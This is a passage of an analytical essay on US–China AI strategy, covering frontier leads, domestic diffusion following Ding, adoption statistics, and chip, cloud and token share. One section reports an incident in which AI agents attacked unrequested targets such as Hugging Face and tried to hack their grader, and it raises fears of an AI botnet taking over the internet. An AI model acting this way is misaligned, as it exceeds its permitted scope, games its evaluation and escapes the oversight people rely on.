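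That conclusion depends on when the returns diminish. A follower that starts self-improvement six months late gains ground only if the leader has already slowed. If self-improvement runs quickly for two years before it hits a limit, the leader stays far ahead for most of that time. Anthropic also argues that a shortage of hardware favours the United States. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and discover better algorithms, and models that do research themselves will strengthen this effect. Amodei's report of faster progress since the summer of 2026 is stronger evidence for the first premise than for the second, since a few months of acceleration could precede either an explosion or a plateau.

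### A contest without a finish line

Many critics object to the word "race". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that no single threshold in AI makes a country all-powerful, and that rivals can and will replicate whatever the leader builds. Arbel and Tokson argue that to make a lead permanent, America would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into lasting submission with a credible threat of annihilation. They think anyone who intends this should say so openly.

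Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. The frontier-first argument can still hold without a finish line, as long as there is a period in which the leader can do something that its rivals cannot later undo.

A small example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026. With access to it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding sees some validity in this argument, but he notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Chinese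 rules on reporting vulnerabilities are ambiguous about who must tell the government what.

Graylin replies that the advantage was brief, because OpenAI soon offered everyone a model about as good at cybersecurity. He is right about the model, but the fixes that Firefox's developers made in the meantime still protect its users. The short lead helped defenders, though it was far from deciding the contest.

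### The four-year nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Graylin stresses how soon the American monopoly ended. Critics also argue that even during the monopoly, the United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union, partly because the early bombs were few and small by later standards.

Mallaby also notes that nobody has dropped an atomic bomb on an enemy since the American monopoly ended, because the consequences of using one became too severe once other countries had them. He concludes that a somewhat stronger China might even be stabilising. But the same history also shows that a monopolist may use its weapon, as America did against Japan.

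How well the analogy fits depends on whether AI power has a threshold. A country that can destroy its enemy's cities has a deterrent, even if the enemy has newer and more numerous bombs, so the Soviet Union did not need to match America to be safe from it. If AI works like this, coming second is good enough. In a contest between hacking and network defence, however, the relative quality of the two sides matters, and a year-old defensive system may be useless against a new attacker. The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs would also matter much more if AI capability were doubling every few months. AI might also help its owners build better AI, whereas the bomb did not help its owners invent the next one.

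China also has nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that many of its nuclear systems have no network connection for a hacker to exploit, and that a country about to lose its deterrent might strike first. Someone who puts the frontier first could reply that enough research could threaten the deterrent by other means. Missile submarines are safe because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, a decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate, and the submarines navies are building now would still be in service. But the leader would still have to manufacture the sensors and put them in the ocean, and China would see it doing so.

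### From a better model to a stronger country

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues that having the best model does not by itself give a country general superiority in AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, he treats frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the world's technology and standards, and AI in machines as separate contests, in which an edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in another. America could keep its lead in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper systems abroad and puts AI into more factories, vehicles and weapons. Kahl considers this outcome likely and calls it an asymmetric form of bipolarity. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races between the two countries, only one of which was a race to innovate.

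Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, applies the point to Amodei's drones, arguing that somebody has to source the minerals, make the components, build the factories, train the units and get the equipment to the war. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify the capability. He would count a cyberattack on American weapons that American systems could not detect or recover from as a serious advantage, but not a higher place on a leaderboard. Similarly, the writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical only of the decisive strategic advantage, not of AI, and that America needs more power plants and factories as well as good models.

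Armies are also slow to adopt software. Graylin says the United States can take more than a year to accredit a model for classified military use. He cites reports that the planners of recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. With delays this long, a country that leads the frontier by several months has no lead in the field.

Anthropic predicts that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Ding disagrees, citing electricity, which took decades to change armed forces and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He suspects AI will be similar, even if it helps to build itself. Three OpenAI engineers who made a product without writing any code by hand still spent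 every Friday for a time cleaning up bad AI output, and an army has far more to reorganise than they did.

A reader who admired Ding's book commented below the essay that it does not take seriously the possibility of massive, rapid improvement. The criticism is fair because a capable AI system could do a lot of the work of its own adoption, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory to make use of itself. Mallaby has considered this possibility and doesn't believe it. Organisations will still argue over who is liable when the system fails and whether customers have agreed to the use of their data, and a more intelligent model would not settle those disputes. A government that thought it was about to lose a war would probably care less about them.

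The objection is stronger for some routes to power than for others. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking what materials each route needs, how long it takes and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. The need for factories, minerals and energy therefore limits the use of AI to produce drones or economic output much more than its use for hacking. Anthropic expects AI to ease these physical limits by speeding up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, but better designs still have to be manufactured.

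The premises look most plausible in cyber conflict and least plausible where a country has to build things. This is a problem for the strong claim, because a government far ahead in hacking could do enormous damage but might still be unable to make a nuclear-armed rival give up its foreign customers.

### Whose advantage is it?

All of this assumes that the leading country controls its own AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of the memo's forecasts, notes that Aschenbrenner's proposal for the government to take over the leading laboratories depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has since weakened his optimism about safety. The review finds his predictions better on computing and energy than on politics.

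Amodei's September essay contains some of the strongest evidence for this objection. It describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself, because he warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but treats it as obedient to the state that built it when he writes about China.

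The two positions are compatible if only careful developers can keep control. Amodei says that projects linked to the Communist Party would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, but the swarm belonged to an American company. Losing control would not support the adoption-first view either, because having many foreign customers is no protection against a system that nobody controls.

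Amodei proposes slowing down only as much as the American lead allows, so that China does not pull ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic's first concrete step was to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if capability were doubling every month, 14 days would be less than half a doubling.

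In Parrack's view, the United States could accept a longer slowdown because its real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in computing power, not the few months between their models. If it gave up some of its lead in models to improve safety and security, it could still match China's pace of research with a fraction of its chips. Even if the two countries' models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

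China might not wait to see whether this works. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing could move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI development, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A large American lead might convince China that it had little time left to act. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted badly even to Amodei's call for restraint, which came with a request to stop selling China powerful chips. Anthropic considers a close race more dangerous than a large lead, because closely matched laboratories have more reason to skip safety tests. Both dangers could be real, in which case a large lead could make American laboratories more careful but Beijing more desperate.

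## The case for putting AI to use at home first

The frontier-first argument is weakest on how a country turns a better model into a stronger economy or army. Supporters of domestic diffusion start from that problem and think a country gains power from AI mainly by using it widely at home, regardless of who built it.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who doubts that armies will absorb AI quickly, has developed the fullest theory behind this view. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examines why industrial revolutions helped some economies overtake others.

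### Ding's theory

The older answer is the "leading sector" account, in which a country pioneers a few new, fast-growing industries, keeps rivals out for a while, and uses the profits to rise. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, FAI's review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summarised the account as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

Ding thinks this account focuses on the wrong technologies and the wrong stage of their history. He is interested in general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Several countries may get such a technology at about the same time. The difference between them is how many industries learn to use it, which takes decades because each industry has to work out its own machines, layouts and routines.

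This work depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant ones. Ding therefore puts most weight on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that spread engineering knowledge. A country with more of it adapts the technology to more industries, which raises productivity across the economy, and it eventually outgrows its rivals.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
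|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | Inventing first and keeping others out | Using the technology in more industries |
| When the gains come | Early, while the monopoly lasts | Decades later |
| Where growth happens | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| What a government should build | Top research and protection against leaks | Broad engineering education |

Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. Drezner writes in a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), that during the first, Britain's trade associations supported many mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught working people in the evenings. As a result, machinery and the factory system spread widely. This case shows how the mechanism could work, but it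 is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because Britain also led in textiles and steam engines.

The second case separates the accounts better. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the celebrated chemists and a dominant chemical industry, so under the leading-sector account it should have overtaken Britain, but the United States did instead. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which were much less glamorous than synthetic dyes but spread through American manufacturing. American companies also applied basic chemical processes in many industries, even though Germany had made more of the discoveries.

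Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese companies did dominate those industries, but Japan did not take the lead. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy, including its services, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s. In addition to the three historical cases, Ding supports the theory by comparing computerisation and software-engineering education across a larger group of countries.

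### What the critics say

The political scientist David Kang has a simpler explanation, that Japan failed to overtake America because it had far fewer people. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, though Ding's figure of about half is more accurate. China has four times as many people as the United States, so Kang thinks it needs only a quarter of American income per head to catch up.

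Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and favours a measure that combines total GDP with GDP per head. If the two are multiplied, and a country has *p* times America's population and *y* times its income per head, its power relative to America's is

*p* × *y* × *y*.

On Ding's measure, China (*p* = 4) would need half of American income per head to match the United States, not a quarter, and Japan (*p* = 0.5) would have needed about 1.4 times American income per head. The measure therefore corrects Kang on China but supports him on Japan, which was never likely to become that much richer per person than the United States. Ding answers that Japan's income per head peaked at around 85 percent of America's and its total GDP at 71 percent. Japan had half of America's population, so the two figures must come from different ways of comparing prices. The Japanese case is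 still evidence that leading in electronics was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that slow computerisation held Japan back.

Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but says the theory is hard to use because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. He adds that if the gains take decades, few politicians will wait for them. Ding answers that researchers can already make a reasonable guess, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. He also thinks governments can use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

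Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise what may be a more serious problem, which is that Ding does not specify which arrangements make for good skill infrastructure. Without that, it is easy to conclude that a country's training must have been good because a technology spread there. Ding concedes that the form of this infrastructure has changed over time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and says that its function stayed the same. This is reasonable as history, but it offers little guidance to a minister deciding what to fund in 2026.

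Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". Ding responds that policies that spread a technology bring small benefits to many people, while policies for a leading industry bring large benefits to a few. This helps explain the present debate, in which Nvidia can lobby for exports and Anthropic for chip controls, but the mid-sized manufacturers that would gain from better AI training have no comparable company to lobby for them.

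### China's AI Plus programme

Many people now associate AI diffusion with China. The State Council's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 include some promises to other countries but mostly concern use at home, in science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. They call for new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

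The guidelines do not define the penetration rate, so it might include both a phone whose owner never opens its assistant and an agent that runs a factory's purchasing. In the roundtable, the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics, and his question applies here. Officials with a 90 percent target have an obvious reason to choose a generous definition.

Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that America is building AI while China is deploying it. Yang describes AI Plus as pushing models into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and notes that the Chinese company Unitree has made more than 5,000 humanoid robots. He thinks Chinese developers had little choice but to optimise, because they lack the best chips and have much less money for computing. Brookings' *China is running multiple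 AI races* similarly attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. If Yang and Brookings are right, Beijing favours deployment partly because China is less able to compete at the frontier, and better chips might change that preference.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes America as betting that frontier capability brings an unassailable advantage, and China as betting on deployment at scale. The bank counts both exports of Chinese technology and its use in China's own economy as part of China's bet, but China could succeed at one and fail at the other. The bank's description of America is also too simple, since the White House has campaigned for exports and complained about slow adoption at home.

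Ding himself does not think China is winning at diffusion. He concludes in his book that the United States is better placed to build the skills that AI needs, and he stresses China's weaknesses in software engineering and in getting businesses to adopt digital technology. He accuses American policymakers of worrying too much about leaks of advanced technology to China and too little about an advantage they already have.

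### Who actually uses AI

The most comparable figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from over a billion Windows computers, then adjusts for phones, other operating systems, internet access and population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for 147 economies.

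| Economy | Earlier report | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | – | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | – | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| China | 15.4% | – | – |
| World | – | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The figures in the oldest column are from Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Most of the January–March figures are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which also puts Norway, Ireland and France at just under 50 percent. The latest quarter's figures for the Emirates, Singapore and the world are from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9, and the other three figures for that quarter are from the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*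 (2026).

The United States has most of the world's frontier developers but ranks 21st in AI adoption. MediaPost's headline, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), slightly overstates the problem, because American use rose and only the rank stood still. Still, the United Arab Emirates has more than twice the American adoption rate. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates* notes that rapid adoption is possible without frontier models or data centres at home. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use. This closely resembles Ding's explanation, although Microsoft sells AI services and has reason to recommend all three. Money matters too, as Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

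In the one comparison that includes both countries, the American adoption rate was well above the Chinese one, which fits poorly with the slogan that America builds and China deploys. China still had more than twice as many users, because it has more than four times as many people of working age. Its rate may also be too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software. It could therefore miss workers whose factories run on AI but who never open a chatbot, and AI Plus is meant to promote this kind of industrial use.

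The measure counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. It shows how many people have tried AI recently, while Ding's theory is about how far AI has changed production, and the two could differ considerably.

Figures for firms should be closer to what Ding means, but countries collect them differently. The US Census Bureau surveys employers of every size, while Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers. Small firms tend to adopt new technology less, so the European method will produce a higher rate even where use is identical. Beijing's targets cover devices and agents, not firms, so they can't be compared with either survey. A firm also counts as a user whether it has reorganised itself around AI or only bought a few subscriptions.

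### Organisations as the bottleneck

Companies seem to find it easier to buy AI subscriptions than to put them to use. Businesses are spending billions on AI tools for their workers, but executives told Peck (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026) that most companies have not worked out what to do next. Even Singapore, which ranks second in the world for AI use, has this problem. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66 percent of AI users there said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, but only 24 percent thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy.

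*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively has a few teams of two or three people who are ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year earlier. These teams quickly finish work that used to take dozens of people months, but in doing so they encroach on the work of the legal, marketing and sales departments, which leads to infighting instead of a company-wide boom. Mollick thinks AI is still built for one person at a time, so a company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. His evidence comes from executives, who may exaggerate, but the pattern would explain how very large individual gains can coexist with modest results for whole firms.

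Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalise this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capability will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

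They think that once someone has found the bottleneck, people should work on widening it, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations or redesigning the regulator. They criticise both people who defend existing institutions as if they could not change and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. If they are right, a government that wants power from AI should spend less effort on a few months' lead in models and more on the hospitals, courts and agencies that have to use them.

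### Trouble for both of the other views

The case for domestic diffusion undercuts the adoption-first view because the user of a technology often gains more than the seller. Suppose a Brazilian manufacturer pays an American company $1 million for AI that saves the manufacturer $5 million. Brazil gains $4 million, while American income rises by at most $1 million minus the cost of running the model. With an open-weight model, American income might not rise at all. Each sale could even reduce the selling country's power relative to the buyer's.

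Most sales are to countries the seller does not regard as rivals, so this loss often won't matter. Exports also bring benefits that the example leaves out, such as influence over the buyer and money for research. But these benefits are separate from the productivity gain, and an exporter has to show that they exist. Market share alone is not evidence that the exporting country has become stronger.

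A problem with the frontier-first view is that a country can build the best AI models and leave them unused. If America's best model saves twice as much labour on each task as China's, but Chinese firms use theirs on three times as many tasks, China saves more labour overall. Mollick points out that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model has just proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while companies are still arguing over how to coordinate their staff.

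The home-first view depends on the other two, however. Yang concedes that somebody has to invent a technology before anyone can adopt it. The Emirates can lead the world in AI use partly because others build the leading models. A country that relies on foreign models also needs continued access to them, and the American order against Anthropic's foreign users interrupted that access for more than two weeks in June 2026.

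### If AI can do the adopting

People who put the frontier first can reply that Ding's mechanism would fail if AI could do much of the work of its own adoption. A country can train only so many engineers a year, but it could copy a model that does an engineer's job much faster. The country with the best AI would then also have the best skill infrastructure. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies by replacing workers and so driving its own diffusion. Ding's response to the roundtable does not answer their question.

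*Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, also expects that transformative effects could come within years instead of decades, particularly through autonomous agents. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* attacks an earlier piece by Narayanan and Kapoor, and suggests that people like Narayanan and Kapoor's view because they want it to be true. That may be so, but wanting a view to be true is not evidence against it.

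The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Kapoor et al. (2025) accept in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until strong AGI arrives. If so, Ding's history is a good guide until then and perhaps a poor one afterwards, and much of the argument is about when strong AGI will arrive.

Mollick's tiny teams are evidence for both sides. They get stuck in large companies when other departments object to their work. But three people who can do the work of a department could also start a competitor, which would have no legal or sales department to object. AI could then spread as new organisations replace old ones, without waiting for the old ones to change. This would be quicker in software than in hospitals or armies, where newcomers need licences, buildings or the state's permission.

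Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI achieves on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. Reorganising a hospital is a very open-ended task, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence that an AI system could do it. Better models may close this gap, but finding out whether a new drug harms patients after three years would still take three years, unless a regulator accepts a simulation instead.

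## Measuring each country's share of chips, clouds and models

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI use. Research groups, market analysts and companies each count part of it, in different units. The choice of unit changes the size of America's lead in chips and clouds, and it changes which country is ahead in models.

### Chips

The most useful public figures on chips come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch converts every chip into H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

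This is theoretical speed, which leaves out how fast a chip gets data from memory, how well thousands of chips work together and how good the software is, all of which matter for answering queries. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

The chip counts are estimates too, and the true figure could easily be 50% higher or a third lower. Nvidia discloses enough for a rough check. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch has to rely on outside analysts for its Huawei estimates.

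In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, though it generously assumes that Huawei makes two million chips.

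Huawei is a quarter of Nvidia's size when measured by number of chips instead of computing power. This probably explains why DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* projects that all Chinese makers of high-end AI chips together will have a world share of about 13 percent in 2026. It bases the estimate on shipments of 2.1 million chips.

Comparing revenue gives a result closer to Epoch's. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Nvidia earned $111 billion from AI computing in only nine months of 2025.

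Measuring in H100 equivalents may understate how useful Huawei's chips are for running models, because how fast a model answers often depends more on a chip's memory speed than on its arithmetic speed. Epoch calculates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar if the Ascend costs about $20,000. But Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

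David Sacks wanted American technology to make up 80 percent of global computing power. It already does if computing power is counted by who designs the chips. Even if China's other chipmakers together matched Huawei's output, China would account for about 7 percent of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia add in 2026, and less if Google's and Amazon's chips are included. The United States could therefore lose share and still meet Sacks's target by this measure.

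In China's own market, by contrast, Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent in 2025 and Nvidia had 55 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huang said in October of that year that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. Both can be right, because IDC counted shipments for the whole year and Huang was describing sales at the time. IDC also counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China, about half of what Epoch estimates Nvidia sold worldwide that year, so IDC probably includes weaker cards that Epoch leaves out.

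### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent. Google alone had about 25 percent, more than any other company.

China's share is larger when computing power is counted by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate, published in October 2026, is based on customs records.

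Smuggling could account for much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent, because Epoch's ownership figures leave it out. Google's 5 million H100 equivalents were a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million, and Chinese companies' 5 percent was about 1 million. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the share could be about 7 to 13 percent.

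Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the two countries' technology, quotes an earlier Epoch estimate that put China at 15 percent in April 2025. Because methods also affect these estimates, a difference of a few points between two of them is weak evidence that anything changed in between.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented computing power to the cloud company that owns it, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Chinese developers rent too. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* describes ByteDance and Alibaba using large volumes of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The country such a chip is counted under depends on whether the measure is design, location or use. Epoch's 5 percent figure therefore understates the computing power Chinese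 laboratories have had, although the American remote-access rule of November 2026 aims to close this route.

### Clouds

Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, publishes the standard figures for clouds, which measure what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 percent of the world market, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

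For the last quarter of 2025, CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 68 percent of the market. Their shares in Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, for the same quarter, are 28, 21 and 14 percent, or 63 percent in total. CRN seems to use a different definition of the market, so the apparent rise from the 63 percent in Synergy's earlier *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) is probably not real. By either count, the three companies have roughly two-thirds of the market, and America's share is higher because Oracle and CoreWeave are American too.

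Synergy's figures cover ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. They leave out computing that a company does for itself, so Meta, which owns an enormous number of AI chips but rents none out, does not appear. They also credit revenue to the company that owns the server, wherever the server is. If a German manufacturer rents an Amazon server in Frankfurt, the money counts towards an American company's share even though the machine, the customer and the data are in Germany.

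For AI in particular, the American lead abroad is probably larger than Synergy's figures suggest. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese providers have been almost completely shut out of AI cloud markets outside China. Huawei reportedly tried to place small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but those plans failed under American pressure. American AI companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023.

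### A query from Jakarta

Suppose a shopkeeper in Jakarta queries an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and an American company hosts the model on Nvidia chips. The query counts toward the American share in measures of chips or cloud use, and toward the Chinese share in measures of model use.

| What is being counted | Country that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Computing power, by chip designer | United States |
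| Spending on cloud services | United States |
| Tokens, by model developer | China |
| Downloads of model weights | China, once, when the host fetched the model |
| People who use AI | Indonesia |
| Revenue | United States, unless the host pays the developer for a licence |

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, found at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia provides resources to help customers run Chinese models on its hardware. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign demand, so Chinese models used abroad usually run on American chips.

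With sixteen hosts, the arrangement is clearly common, but its share of the world's AI use is unknown. A host may list a model that hardly anyone uses, and some foreign customers go directly to DeepSeek.

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick see a contradiction in American policy, because spreading American chips and clouds also brings users to Chinese models. They have a point, although the American host and Nvidia both get paid for the Jakarta query. The Chinese developer may get paid too. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

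### Counting tokens across the whole stack

Sriram Krishnan has proposed measuring market share by the tokens that models process. This would be complicated, because every company that runs models, in both China and America, would have to report how many tokens it processed, with which model and on whose chips.

Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what counts as American. Suppose that out of every 100 tokens, 50 come from American models, 40 from Chinese models on American clouds and chips, and 10 from Chinese models on Chinese clouds and chips. The American models all run on American hardware. America's share is then

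- 50 percent if every layer has to be American,
- 77 percent if each token is divided equally among its chip, cloud and model (50 + 40 × 2/3),
- 90 percent if one American layer is enough.

An official could choose among these after seeing the results, and Sacks's 80 percent falls between two of them.

### What OpenRouter shows

People who want token counts use OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. It publishes weekly counts for each model.

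*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, February 2026) reported the figure that many later discussions start from. The 61 percent was a share of the tokens going to the most popular models on OpenRouter, so it left out less popular models there and all AI use outside OpenRouter.

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and together accounted for 111 trillion of those tokens. The other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion.

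Chinese models in the top nine therefore accounted for 85 percent of the top nine's tokens but only 53 percent of the whole service's. The other 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, so China's true share could be anywhere from 53 percent, if those models were all American, to 91 percent, if they were all Chinese.

The following week, the listed Chinese models reached 166 trillion tokens, up 49 percent, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese finance portal. One DeepSeek model accounted for 100 trillion. The item gives no total for the service, so the Chinese models' share can't be calculated from it.

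These figures change fast, so a lead gained within a year could presumably be lost as quickly. Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In the last week of November 2025, eight of the top nine models were still from outside China, and xAI's Grok ranked first, according to 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*.

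The same article warns against reading OpenRouter's figures as world market share, since they omit developers' own services, the big clouds, private installations and consumer apps. Chu (2026) made this mistake in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, published in China's Global Times, by presenting one week's OpenRouter total as the number of tokens AI models processed worldwide. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because a developer who signs up to compare many models is more likely than most to switch to a cheap one, while a bank that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic.

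A different 60 percent figure appears in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which reports that Chinese models had about that share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026. The figure doesn't cover American companies that don't use OpenRouter.

### Tokens and money

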